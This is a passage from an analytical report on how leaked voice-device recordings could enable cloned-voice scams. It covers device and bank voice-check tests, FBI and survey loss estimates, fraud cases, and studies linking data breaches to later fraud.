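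No device mistook an ordinary computer voice for its owner's, but clones of the owner's voice often passed. The Amazon device accepted clones from all four programs in the final tests, the Google device from three and the Apple device from one. Both the Amazon and Google devices accepted a clone made from 14 seconds of clean speech. None of the speech samples contained the wake word.

Recordings of the real owner also worked. The Apple device ignored them at first, but the researchers found a simple way around this. They don't consider such recordings much of a threat, because it is hard to get a clean recording of somebody saying a wake word without their help. A leak from a smart speaker could make it easier, because the stored commands may begin with that word. The thief would still need to play the recording close enough for the device to pick it up, so the danger comes mainly from people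 who can get into the home or put a sound source near the device.

The tests covered one model from each maker, in good conditions. They show that these checks can fail and that some are much stricter than others, but not how often the checks would fail in any given home.

### What this means for banks

Some banks use a customer's voice to identify them, and staff may also act on a phone call because they recognise the caller's voice. The home devices are only indirect evidence about banks, because a bank can set a stricter threshold for accepting a voice, look for signs of synthetic speech, and check the phone number or the customer's past behaviour. A bank also has to recognise people over a phone line, which carries less of the voice than a microphone a metre away picks up.

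A voice check compares the caller's voiceprint with the one on file. Developers of cloning systems measure their success by nearly the same comparison, so improving their similarity scores also tends to produce clones that a voice check will accept. Tang and Groh argue that a bank's system would probably accept clones as the customer, even some that human listeners would take for somebody else. They base this on how such systems learn and did not test it on a bank.

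A stricter similarity threshold is only a partial answer because it rejects genuine speakers as well as clones. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, a quarter of the pairs of real recordings from the same speaker scored below 0.57. In the November 2026 experiment, clones made from 24 seconds of speech scored 0.569 on average. If the two scales matched, which they may not, a threshold high enough to reject the average clone would also reject about a quarter of genuine attempts. Commercial systems may be better at separating clones from genuine speakers, but they face the same trade-off.

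Software that detects synthetic speech can add protection, but its performance varies widely with the cloning system used, which a bank can't control. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on speech from their 18 cloning systems. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector wrongly flags real speech as often as it misses fakes. The median across the detectors was below 1% for the cloning system that was easiest to detect and 41% for the hardest, when guessing would give 50%.

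A customer cannot easily change their voice after a leak, as they could a password, so a bank should treat a matching voice as weak evidence of identity and require another check before it moves money. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) also argues that organisations can no longer rely on a familiar voice without a further check. That check should not be a date of birth or an address, because a thief may have found those in the same leak.

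### Three leaks compared

Three invented examples show what a leak might contain. The first is a transcript in which Ruth mentions her parents by name and talks about a trip to Spain, stored with her father's phone number. The second is a ten-second command shouted over a television, in a file that doesn't name the speaker. The third is a clear twenty-minute recording of a job interview, stored with a scan of the applicant's passport.

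| Leak | Enough speech | Clean sound | Known identity | Person to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript with family names | No audio | No audio | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy ten-second command | Borderline | Doubtful | No | No |
| Interview with passport | Yes | Yes | Yes, from an official document | Not for a distress scam |

The noisy command is the only one of the three recordings that certainly comes from a smart-speaker user, and it is probably the least useful to a criminal. A voice clone made from it might be passable, but the thief does not know whose voice it is or who would pay to help that person. The same recording would be much more dangerous if it could be linked to an account with a name and a list of contacts.

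A thief can't clone a voice from the transcript, but can learn from it whom to call, what to say and whose voice to look for. If Ruth has posted a video of herself online, the thief could clone her voice from the video and use the transcript to plan the call. The thief may not need a clone, because a text message from a "new number" that mentions the trip to Spain could work too.

The interview gives the best voice clone and the most reliable identity details. It suits a criminal who wants to pose as the applicant, for instance to a bank that asks for a date of birth and then checks the caller's voice. For a distress scam, the thief would also need a relative to call, and a passport doesn't normally list phone numbers for the holder's parents. The thief would have to find a relative's number elsewhere, perhaps on social media.

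Suppose a device maker holds recordings of 10,000 speakers. Half the speakers have enough clean speech on file for a convincing clone, and one in twenty has a relative's phone number linked to the recordings. If the two are unrelated, 250 speakers have both (10,000 × 0.5 × 0.05), which makes them ready-made targets. The maker could cut that number by 90%, to 25, either by deleting audio until only one speaker in twenty had enough for a clone or by removing phone numbers until only one speaker in 200 had a relative's number on file.

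Removing the phone number and deleting the audio help equally only if the thief can't get the missing part elsewhere. Removing the number helps more if the person has hours of video online, while deleting the audio helps more if they have never posted a recording but their family is easy to find.

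## Measuring the losses from cloned-voice scams

Two widely reported totals for 2025 are the $893 million in losses from all complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI and an estimated $148 billion in losses from all online scams and crimes against Americans. Neither measures cloned-voice scams alone, which probably account for a small part of both.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes reports of online crime from individuals and businesses. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) "AI related", and they accounted for $893 million of the losses (4.3%). The FBI had not published figures for AI-related complaints before, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so these figures cannot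 show whether AI-related fraud is growing.

A complaint gets the label if it mentions AI. It could come from a father who heard a cloned voice, a company that received an email written by a chatbot or, presumably, an investor who put money into a fake AI firm.

| AI-related category | Complaints | Losses | Share of AI-related losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 71% | $145,000 |
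| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 3.4% | $224,000 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.1% | $30,400 |
| Distress scams | Not given | Just over $5 million | 0.6% | Not known |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 100% | $39,900 |

The FBI treats distress scams as a type of confidence fraud, so the third and fourth rows should not be added together. It gives the $5 million figure in its chapter on AI, but does not make clear whether this covers only complaints that mention AI. The full list of AI-related crime types, most of which the table leaves out, adds up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, less than the FBI's totals for AI-related complaints. The figures in the FBI's main tables also fall short of their totals, presumably because some complaints have no crime type.

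None of these categories covers only cloned-voice scams. In investment fraud, criminals use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to make fake videos of celebrities. Some of those videos contain cloned voices, but a criminal doesn't need a smart speaker's recordings to imitate a celebrity. In business email compromise, the criminal may have used a chatbot to write the email and never phoned anyone. Romance fraudsters use AI to create fake profiles and scripts.

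Other categories will also include some cloned-voice scams. A complaint about a fake kidnapping, for example, could go under extortion, where AI-related losses were $2.9 million.

The average loss is also a misleading guide to whether AI makes fraud more lucrative, because investment fraud accounts for almost all of the difference between AI-related complaints and complaints overall. The average loss is $39,900 for AI-related complaints and $20,699 for all complaints. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100.

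### Why the count could be too low

Most scam victims do not report the crime to the FBI. Gallup's survey report *United States of Scams* (2026) found that 79% of victims had reported the scam to at least one organisation, most often a bank, but only 13% had reported it to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

People are probably more likely to report a large loss than a small one. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, far below the FBI's average of $20,699, although the FBI's figure includes businesses, and large losses raise an average more than a median. If the unreported scams are mostly small, the 13% that are reported account for much more than 13% of the money lost, and the real losses are well under 7.7 times the reported ones (1 ÷ 0.13).

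The reporting rate is also uncertain. *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026) is based on a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey of 3,110 US adults. Its summary gives 9% as the share who lost money or data and 4% as the share who reported the incident to the authorities. If the 4% refers to everyone surveyed, nearly half of the victims reported, and someone scaling up the official count to include unreported cases would multiply it by about 2. If it refers only to victims, the multiplier would be 25.

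Other victims report the fraud without mentioning AI, because they never learn that the criminal used it. A finance clerk may know only that the caller was not the chief executive. In investment fraud, complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses, and the FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be right, but the gap would look the same if most of the fraudsters had not used AI.

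### Why it could be too high

Some victims blame a clone when the caller was a human actor. Distress scams are older than cloning software, and they still work without it. KCUR (2025), a Kansas City public radio station, reported on a federal indictment of 13 people over a scheme in which callers used scripts to persuade elderly people to send cash for fake legal fees. Prosecutors believe the scheme hit more than 400 people and cost them more than $5 million, about as much as the FBI's figure for all distress scams in 2025.

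A father who has just lost £4,000 may find it easier to believe that a computer copied his daughter's voice than that he mistook a stranger for her. But people do mistake one real person's voice for another's, as Tang and Groh's listeners sometimes did even when the speakers weren't crying and no bad phone line distorted their voices. A parent should do better with a child's voice, though perhaps not much better when the call is only sobbing and a few words.

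A recording of the call might show whether the voice was cloned, but most people don't record their calls. Even a recording may not be enough, since the detectors that Jin and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on speech from some cloning systems.

Nobody knows how far these errors offset one another. The most important error probably differs between families and firms. A parent who gets a distress call is likely to have heard of voice cloning and to suspect it, while a company may report a fraudulent transfer without considering how the caller produced the voice.

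### Two national estimates

Gallup avoided the reporting problem by asking a representative sample of adults whether a scammer had deceived them into losing money (Malek Ash, 2026, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*). It surveyed 5,173 people by web and mail, starting on 8 January 2026. Six percent said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025, which Gallup scaled up to 15.1 million adults. From the amounts these people gave, Gallup estimated total losses of at least $68 billion, more than four times the $16 billion reported to the FTC.

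Gallup's definition leaves out most identity theft and card fraud. Gallup also asked only about each household's most expensive scam of the year, which makes the total too low for households that fell for several. But it counted the amount originally lost, even if the victim later got some of it back.

Six percent of the 5,173 respondents is about 310 people. Each represents nearly 49,000 adults on average, so one person who lost $100,000 would add almost $5 billion to the national total before any adjustment for extreme answers. Half of the scams cost between $125 and $2,000, but a few victims lost tens of thousands, which raised the mean to $5,578. A survey of this size can therefore give a good estimate of how many people lose money to scams, but a much rougher estimate of how much they lose.

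*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that 12% of the scams in Gallup's survey involved AI or a deepfake. That is probably around 60 scams, and it depends on victims' own judgement of whether the scammer used AI. AI fraud cost $8.2 billion, or 12% of $68 billion, only if scams involving AI cost the same on average as other scams. That figure would still include scams without cloned voices, because AI could also mean a chatbot or a fake picture in an advert. Phone calls started only 15% of the scams in the survey, though they played some part in 45%.

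The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, scaled up the FBI's figures instead. Its *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the true cost of all online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion and that of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both estimates, and the federation's estimate for cryptocurrency fraud, are about 7.1 times the FBI's figures. The federation seems to have used the same multiplier throughout, which assumes that victims report 14% of their losses whatever the crime.

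The federation's announcement gives no source for the multiplier, and using the same one for every kind of fraud is hard to justify. A company that wires $5 million to a fraudster is surely more likely to call the FBI than a shopper who loses $100 on a fake website. The announcement also wrongly describes AI-enabled fraud as adding "another" $6.3 billion. The FBI applies its AI label to complaints already in its total, so the $6.3 billion is part of the $148.2 billion.

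These estimates are better evidence of who loses money to scams in general than of who loses it to cloned voices. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints the FBI received but accounted for 39% of the losses, an average of $112,000 per complaint. Gallup found that people of different ages were about equally likely to lose money to a scam, so older people may lose more each time without being deceived more often. Lower-income adults were more likely to be victims, and 58% of lower-income households that experienced a scam said it had caused moderate or severe financial hardship.

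### Four scams and the evidence for a clone

Individual cases can show how criminals use cloned voices, but the evidence that they used one at all varies a great deal.

| Case | Amount | Method | Outcome | Evidence of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharon Brightwell, Florida, 2025 | $15,000 | Call from a crying "daughter" after a car crash | Paid in cash | She recognised the voice |
| Deborah Del Mastro, California, 2026 | $5,400 | Fake kidnapping | Wired to Mexico; police investigating | She recognised the voice |
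| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | About $25.6 million | Video call with a fake finance chief and colleagues | Paid | Police account; several people impersonated on one call |
| Executive impersonation, several countries, 2024–2026 | More than $129 million (alleged) | Calls from a fake CEO, then fake lawyers | Three arrests; extradition pending | Indictment, not yet tested at trial |

Sharon Brightwell told WFLA, a Florida television station, that she heard her daughter crying on the phone and saying she had been in a crash. Her daughter was safe, but a man posing as a lawyer then asked Brightwell for $15,000 in bail, and she handed the cash to a driver.

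In May 2026, a man called Deborah Del Mastro and said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played what sounded like the daughter saying that she was sorry and scared. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours, wiring money from several places, until she reached the grocery store where he had promised to release her daughter. She then called her daughter, who had been at work all day. Arshad reports that Del Mastro does not expect to get the money back.

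Both women were sure they had heard their daughters, but neither account includes a recording that an expert could test. Del Mastro heard only a short burst of panic before the caller cut it off. A cloning program can produce that easily because it doesn't have to answer questions, but it is also the easiest kind of speech for an actor to fake. A clone is plausible in both cases, and perhaps likely, though an assessor should not count either as confirmed.

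The evidence of cloning is stronger in the Hong Kong case. A finance worker at the engineering firm Arup received a message about a payment and suspected phishing. He put his doubts aside after a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues, whose faces and voices he recognised. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake. Actors alone could probably not have imitated several people he knew on video. But the faces may have persuaded him as much as the voices did, so the HK$200 million he paid out cannot all be attributed to voice cloning.

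The largest case is only an allegation so far. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an indictment on 5 November. Police had arrested one defendant in the UK and two in Spain between June and September. The department calls the technology "super intelligence", but the defendants allegedly used a familiar method with better tools.

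ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) describes the alleged scheme from the indictment. An employee would get a call in the chief executive's voice, or see the executive's image, and hear that the company needed help with a confidential deal. The caller would tell the employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm who were also working on the deal. The defendants allegedly played the lawyers too, and reassured employees who wanted confirmation. The employee would then wire the money to an account the group controlled.

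Prosecutors say the fraud took place between July 2024 and February 2026. ABC lists losses for six victims, including two US hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. The six lost between $2.7 million and $11.6 million each, about $32 million in total. According to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, the defendants targeted thousands of companies, so most attempts presumably failed.

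An indictment is better evidence than a victim's impression, because investigators may have messages, software or bank records that the victim never saw. But the defence has not yet had a chance to challenge it.

If the allegations are true, they suggest that the FBI's count misses a lot of executive impersonation. $129 million over 20 months averages about $77 million a year, whereas the losses reported in all AI-related complaints of business email compromise in 2025 came to $30.3 million. Some of the victims were outside the US and may never have complained to the FBI. Others may have complained before anyone knew that the executive's voice was artificial.

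### A large collection of incidents that isn't a count

Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, gathered a much larger set of cases. They searched the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI incident monitor, and records from the FTC and the FBI's complaint centre for terms such as "voice" combined with terms such as "clone" or "deepfake". The search returned 734 incidents, and they kept 569 after reading each one. They also collected 2,221 Reddit posts and comments, and 1,067 reports that people submitted directly to them.

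Those 1,067 reports came from only 187 people, an average of nearly six each. Ninety-six of the 187 were voice actors, who have unusual reasons to worry about cloning, and 71 were members of the general public. The form accepted suspected incidents as well as experienced ones, and one YouTuber described a misuse of their voice that they expected but that had not happened.

Two researchers labelled each risk they found in the material. Both read the same 20% of each collection line by line, compared their labels and settled disagreements by discussion. Their agreement on this sample was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then divided the remaining 80% between them. They identified 82 specific risks in six broad groups, from failures of voice authentication to psychological harm.

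The researchers used their labels consistently (kappa = 0.81), but the incidents may not have happened as people described them, and may not have involved a clone. Sharma and colleagues state that their list does not measure how common or severe the harms are, or what causes them. It would therefore be a mistake to add the three collections together and count 3,857 cases of voice cloning. Some Reddit comments may also discuss incidents that are in the databases, and one incident can involve several risks.

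The study is more useful as a guide to what the loss figures leave out.

### Fear, shame and lost trust

A distress scam can do harm even if nobody pays. If Del Mastro had called her daughter before sending any money, her loss would have been $0 in every table above, but she would still have spent part of a day believing that a cartel was holding her child.

Surveys suggest that emotional harm is common after scams of all kinds. In Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), 73% of adults whose household had experienced a scam said it had damaged their mental health or wellbeing. The figure for victims in GASA's survey was 59%. In longer interviews with 20 people from affected households, many told Gallup that the emotional effects were worse than the financial ones. There are no separate figures for cloned-voice scams. Their emotional effects might be worse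 because the victim hears someone they love in danger, or easier to bear because few people would blame a parent for responding.

Voice cloning can harm the person whose voice is copied as well as anyone tricked into paying. A public servant told Sharma and colleagues that fake calls in his voice used to be grainy and obvious but had become convincing, and that his wife had panicked several times. He also described constant shame about what embarrassment might come next. Voice actors reported that people had used clones of their voices in pornography. In Baltimore, a school athletic director allegedly used a clone of the principal's voice to fabricate racist and antisemitic remarks, which put the principal in physical danger. No one sent money in that case, so it would not add to an estimate of fraud losses.

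The third kind of loss affects people who may never receive a scam call. One jobseeker told Sharma and colleagues of worrying about whether a remote interviewer was a real person and whether companies might be collecting applicants' voices. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) describes people screening calls, ignoring messages and trying to work out whether urgent requests are genuine. These precautions are sensible, but they take time and sometimes go wrong. For example, Ruth's father may hang up if she really does crash her car and calls for help from a stranger's phone.

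### A range for the United States in 2025

A reasonable estimate can start from the FBI categories in which a cloned voice is most likely to have imitated someone the payer knew. The right-hand column shows the reported losses multiplied by 7.1 as a generous allowance for unreported crime. That figure appears to be the Consumer Federation of America's multiplier.

| Category | Reported losses | Scaled up by 7.1 |
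|---|---|---|
| Distress scams | $5 million | $36 million |
| AI-related confidence and romance fraud, probably including distress scams | $19 million | $135 million |
| AI-related business email compromise | $30 million | $215 million |
| Both AI-related categories | $49 million | $350 million |

A defensible range for US losses to cloned-voice scams in 2025 is therefore about $5 million to $350 million. The range is wide because almost nobody has checked whether individual scams used a clone. It leaves out investment fraud that uses cloned celebrity voices, and it is not a statistical confidence interval.

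The lower figure counts only reported losses from distress scams. It assumes that losses from unreported cases roughly offset reported losses from calls made by an actor rather than a cloned voice, and that businesses lost nothing. The second assumption is hard to defend if prosecutors prove their case. The five US organisations in ABC's list lost $20.4 million over the 20 months of the alleged scheme, or about $12 million a year. Adding that would raise the lower figure to $17 million.

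The upper figure assumes that every dollar in the two AI-related categories involved a cloned voice and that victims reported only a seventh of their losses. Both assumptions probably make the figure too high. But it leaves out complaints in which the victim did not mention AI. Businesses reported $3.05 billion in losses to email compromise of all kinds, and if cloned voices played a part in 5% of that, the reported losses alone would be about $150 million. The total could exceed $350 million if such cases are common and many more go unreported.

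Someone assessing a smart speaker or toy should concentrate on scams against families, where losses range from about $5 million to $135 million a year. That is about 4 cents to $1 for each of the roughly 130 million US households. These figures cover voices cloned from any source, including public videos, so stored recordings from voice devices can account for only part of the losses.

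## Tracing a scam back to a leak

Cloned-voice scams may cost American families $5 million to $135 million a year, but a device maker's recordings are relevant only to the losses they helped cause. As of December 2026, no police force, court or forensic examiner appears to have published a finding that a scam used audio leaked from a voice device. This is only weak evidence that leaks are harmless, because it is very hard to establish where the audio used to clone a voice came from.

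### What it would take to prove a link

To prove that a scam used leaked audio, someone would have to identify the audio used to clone the voice, find it among leaked recordings, and rule out other places where the criminal could have got it.

Investigators usually can't get the recording that a criminal used to clone a voice. Suppose a criminal calls Ruth's father using a clone of her voice. Even a recording of the call probably wouldn't reveal which clip of Ruth the criminal used, because a program could make much the same voice from any of a hundred clips. Investigators would need the file itself, either from the criminal's computer or from a cloning service that keeps what its customers upload. If the criminal ran a free model at home, they could get the file only from that computer, which may be in another country.

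Comparing that file with a leaked set would be easy with a copy of the set, but the maker may have since deleted the recordings, and the thieves may never have published them. It may also be unclear whether the audio leaked at all. After the CloudPets leak, the company that owned the toys said it could not "detect any breach on our message and image data", according to ITPro's *IoT CloudPet toys hacked, possibly leaking voice messages*.

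Some clips are easier to trace than others. The recording of a command Ruth gave her speaker probably exists only in the maker's systems, so finding that exact file on a scammer's computer would almost prove that it came from there. A voice message she also sent to six friends would be weaker evidence, because the scammer could have got it from one of them.

Even an exact match wouldn't prove that the leak caused the loss. If the criminal would otherwise have cloned Ruth's voice from a video she had posted, her father would have lost the £4,000 anyway. An assessor deciding whether the maker should delete its recordings needs to know how many losses deletion would have prevented, which may be fewer than the scams that used leaked audio.

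### Hijacked messaging accounts

The closest known cases involve messaging apps, where criminals take over one person's account at a time.

In July 2026, Hong Kong police described a victim who received WhatsApp voice messages from his father's account. The voice asked him to transfer HK$1 million to a friend, and then another HK$2 million. He thought the voice and way of speaking were extremely like his father's, and he kept paying until his savings account was empty. He had lost more than HK$10 million (about US$1.3 million) by the time police contacted him and he learned that criminals had stolen his father's WhatsApp account, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港有騙徒偽裝受害者父親發訊息詐騙千萬港元* (2026).

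The police had received more than 150 reports of hijacked WhatsApp accounts in two weeks. They warned that scammers "may use AI to fake the voices of people close to you", as translated in Frank on Fraud's *New WhatsApp AI Voice Clone Scam Is Hitting Hard*. This general warning does not establish that the father's voice was a clone, and the police did not say where a sample would have come from. His old voice messages are an obvious possible source if the hijackers could play them.

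Reports from Russia and Ukraine describe similar scams on Telegram. In Russia, attackers reportedly feed an AI service all the voice messages a user has sent in personal chats (www1.ru, *Telegram Hacking with AI*, 2024). Police in the Kyiv region have warned of criminals who take over an account and send all its contacts short AI-generated voice messages asking for loans (Romanchenko, *New scam schemes*).

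If these reports are right, criminals are willing to use private recordings when the recordings are easy to get. But a messaging account is more useful to them than a leak from a smart speaker, because it provides the voice and the contacts and lets them send the request from an account the payer already trusts. A speaker leak might provide the voice and some contacts, but the criminals would still have to call from an unfamiliar number.

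### Recordings that anyone can find

When investigators and officials say where scammers get voice samples, they usually point to public recordings.

The best evidence concerns executives. McWalters (2026), in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, reports that attackers clone voices from keynotes, earnings calls and interviews, then use the clones to call company help desks and ask for access to locked accounts. McWalters works at Google Cloud and draws on research by Google's threat intelligence group and on cases handled by Mandiant, its security consultancy. Attackers would not need to break into a smart speaker to get recordings of a chief executive who speaks to investors every quarter.

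There is less evidence about families. The Northern Territory Government's *AI voice cloning increases 'Hi Mum' scam risk*, an Australian public notice, lists social media, voicemail and other public sources of audio. Mumbai Live reports that Indian law enforcement has warned of thieves who use recordings from social media to imitate children and tell their parents that the children are under arrest. These warnings are plausible, but they don't explain how anyone traced the audio. An officer who finds videos of a victim's daughter online may reasonably assume that the scammer used them.

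Scammers may also collect the audio themselves. Mothership's *M'sia police warn against speaking even for 3 seconds* (2025) reports that two Malaysian police officers warned about silent phone calls, in which scammers supposedly record whoever answers. A single "hello?" is probably too short for a good clone, but someone who keeps asking who is there might provide enough audio. The scammer would also know which phone number the voice belongs to, but not whom to call next.

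### How much a leak could add

Public audio is free, and a criminal can choose a clip in which the person speaks clearly and at length. Stolen recordings take money or effort to obtain, and many are two-second commands. On this view, leaks add almost nothing, because criminals already have more audio than they can use.

Some people, though, have no public audio. Ruth's father may never have posted a video, but he may talk to a speaker every day. For someone like him, a leak could make cloning possible for the first time. Young children don't have their own accounts, but many parents post videos of them, so a child's voice may already be public. The Indian warning was about children whose voices had come from social media.

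A leak may also connect a voice to names, relatives and phone numbers. *Audio Deepfakes* (2024), from the US law firm Bradley, describes scammers who combine cloned voices with leaked personal information to deceive customer service staff at financial firms. In such scams, the leak may supply only the personal information.

But criminals can also buy family details. Fox News' *AI voice scams can clone your family’s voice* points out that data brokers, which compile and sell personal profiles, can supply relatives' names and phone numbers. The second reply is therefore weaker for people already in these databases. A leak gives criminals the most new material on people whose voices and family details aren't already available elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured how many users of voice devices fit that description.

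News coverage of large voice leaks doesn't fill the gap. MyBusiness.com's *Millions of leaked voice recordings raise new AI fraud risks* (2026) treats the exposure of the Abceed language app's files as a warning of what criminals could do. Gadget Review's *40,000 AI Workers Hit by Huge Voice Data Theft* does much the same for Mercor, the recruitment firm. The risk to 40,000 people is worth taking seriously, but that figure doesn't show how many scams followed.

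### What happened after very large data breaches

Researchers have better data on breaches of card numbers, passwords and identity details. Even with that data, they can rarely trace one victim's loss to a particular breach, so they look for a rise in fraud across a whole population.

*Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu, 2026) combines US data on identity theft victims and data breaches from 2008 to 2021. The victim data come from six rounds of a national survey on identity theft, with responses weighted to represent the whole population. They include 41,091 people who said someone had successfully misused their information. For the breach data, the researchers took a public database kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, removed duplicates and added reports from health regulators and two states, which gave them 39,794 breaches. Nobody had disclosed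 the number of exposed records for 13,808 of these, so the researchers estimated it.

They then estimated what each theft cost the victim, counting money never recovered, legal fees, medical care and counselling, and the hours spent sorting out the problem, valued at the average wage. The average cost per victim, in 2021 dollars, fell from $1,110 in 2008 to $245 in 2016, and was $296 in 2021. The researchers attributed much of the fall to chip cards and better fraud detection, but the survey's sample also changed in 2016, so some of the drop may not be real.

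To test whether breaches lead to more identity theft, the researchers looked at breaches of at least 10 million records and treated any within three months of each other as one event. This left 19 events. For each, they compared the typical monthly number of victims in the six months before the breach and in a six-month period afterwards. They tried nine starting points for the later period, from the month of the breach to eight months after it, because people don't discover identity theft immediately.

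When the later period began one or two months after the breach, the number of victims was significantly higher, by about 175,000 to 190,000 a month. For comparison, the 2021 survey implies 23.9 million victims in a year, or about 2 million a month. With a delay of three months or more, the rise was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also ran a placebo test on months without a very large breach and found no significant rise at any delay.

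The placebo result makes a general upward trend a less likely explanation, but the finding is still fragile. Nineteen events is a small sample, and testing nine delays makes it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance. The survey also did not run continuously. Alkarmi and colleagues filled the gaps by assuming steady growth between rounds, so some of the monthly figures are estimates. Nearly 74% of victims also didn't know how the thief had got their information.

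### Social cost and settlements

The researchers applied their method to breaches at the card processor Heartland, the retailer Target and the credit bureau Equifax. For their lower estimate, they multiplied the rise in victims over six months by the cost per victim. For Target, that is 59,714 extra victims a month × 6 months × $853, or about $306 million.

| Breach | Records | Settlement | Lower estimate | Lower estimate ÷ settlement | Upper estimate |
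|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland, January 2009 | 130 million | $107 million | $593 million | 5.5 | $179.1 billion |
| Target, December 2013 | 40 million | $18.5 million | $306 million | 16.5 | $4.06 billion |
| Equifax, September 2017 | 147 million | Up to $700 million | $264 million | 0.4 | $1.72 billion |

In a version of the paper for a 2026 workshop on the economics of information security, Alkarmi and colleagues say the cost of the Target breach was about 18 times the settlement. But the dollar amounts they use, which are the same in both versions, give a ratio of 16.5. The comparison also uses only Target's settlement with the states, so it leaves out anything the company paid to customers or banks.

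The Heartland figure needs more caution. January 2009 seems to fall between the 2008 and 2012 surveys, where the monthly numbers assume steady growth. Annual victims rose from 11.7 million to 16.6 million between those surveys. By a rough calculation, that growth alone would raise the monthly number of victims by about 60,000 between the midpoints of the "before" and "after" periods. The researchers attribute a rise of 88,956 victims a month to the breach, but most of it could come from that assumed growth.

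The upper estimate tries to include harm that comes later. It assumes that stolen records lose 20% of their usefulness each month. The researchers divided the number of identity theft victims in each month by the number of breached records still in circulation, after this discount, and fitted a curve to the results. The estimated number of victims from a breach in a given month is then:

records exposed × 0.8^(months since the breach) × victims per remaining record

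The calculation adds up these monthly figures from two months after the breach to the end of 2021, then multiplies the total by the cost per victim. The weakness is the formula's last term, which counts every victim of identity theft and so attributes all identity theft to breaches, even when a thief got the victim's details in some other way.

For Heartland this gives 171.8 million victims, more than the number of records exposed. The estimated cost of $179.1 billion is also about twelve times the study's own figure for all identity theft in the United States in 2012. An assessor should ignore the Heartland estimate. The Equifax estimate of 6.95 million victims over more than four years is less extreme but rests on the same assumption.

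The case that companies pay less than the harm they cause is therefore strongest for Target and unclear for Equifax. Equifax's settlement more than covered the cost of its breach if the lower estimate is right, but covered about 40% of it if the upper one is.

### Two other attempts to measure the link

*Assessing the Feasibility of Modelling the Link Between Data Breaches and Fraud* (2025), which the UK government commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics, concludes that a basic model is possible. Its first estimate is that breaches in 2023 led to about 437,000 additional fraud victims over the following 12 months, or 11% of all fraud victims, at a cost of about £755 million.

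Nearly everything in Frontier Economics' model depends on one Australian survey, by Morgan and Voce (2022). In that survey, people who had been notified of a breach were 34% more likely to become fraud victims in the next 12 months than people who had not. Frontier Economics puts the yearly risk of fraud without a breach at 5.9%, so the increase is about two percentage points (0.34 × 5.9%). It then multiplies that increase by the number of people affected.

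The 34% may not all be due to breaches. People with many online accounts are likely to receive more breach notices and also to encounter more scams. The figure could also be too low, because some people in the comparison group had presumably been in a breach without hearing about it. Frontier Economics acknowledges that the figure could be wrong in either direction and recommends caution with the results.

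A 2019 US study by Moore, Turner and Walker, *Data Flows, Technology, and the Need for National Privacy Legislation*, reached the opposite conclusion, finding no evidence that breaches lead to more consumer harm. The Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC) produced it with the technology arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and said it hoped the study would contribute to a federal privacy law that overrides state laws. The Chamber's members would benefit from the finding, which is a reason to check the argument closely but not to dismiss it.

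PERC's national figures make a large effect of breaches on identity theft seem unlikely. Breaches increased between 2005 and 2018, while the share of people who suffered identity theft each year stayed between 4.35% and 6.63%. PERC also studied data on 27 million people enrolled in credit monitoring, about 5 million of them because of a breach, and summarized the study in *Data Flows, Technology, and the Need for National Privacy Legislation* (2019). The people affected by a breach showed no more signs of identity theft than the others. But everyone in the data had credit monitoring, and some may have bought it because they already had reason to worry.

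A more serious problem is that the third part of the study compares identity theft linked to a single breach with identity theft from every source. PERC looked at 24 large breaches and found that the highest rate of identity theft linked to any of them was 2.5%. PERC's *Study Finds No Evidence Data Breaches Increase Risk of Consumer Harm* treats this as reassuring because the average rate in the general population, from all sources, is 5.32%. But if the cases linked to that breach came on top of the usual ones, the breach raised its victims' risk by almost half (2.5 ÷ 5.32).

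Together, the three studies suggest that some breaches probably cause additional fraud, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much. PERC's flat national rate and the small number of extra victims per record after the Equifax breach both suggest that the typical stolen record does little harm.

### What carries over to voices

A stolen recording could remain useful to thieves for years, whereas card numbers lose their value once banks replace the cards. That makes a recording more like a national insurance number, which Frontier Economics classes as data whose added risk does not fade over time. The harm from a voice leak might therefore be spread over a long period, with no jump in the first few months for researchers to detect.

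Saturation probably applies to voice recordings too. Alkarmi and colleagues found that the number of victims per breached record fell steeply as more records leaked, and suggest that many people in the Equifax breach were already compromised. PERC found leaked data on the dark web for 70% of the general population. If criminals already have many recordings of Ruth's voice, another hour adds little. The first recording of her father might add much more, so an assessor should count the people whose voices a leak makes available for the first time rather than the hours of audio.

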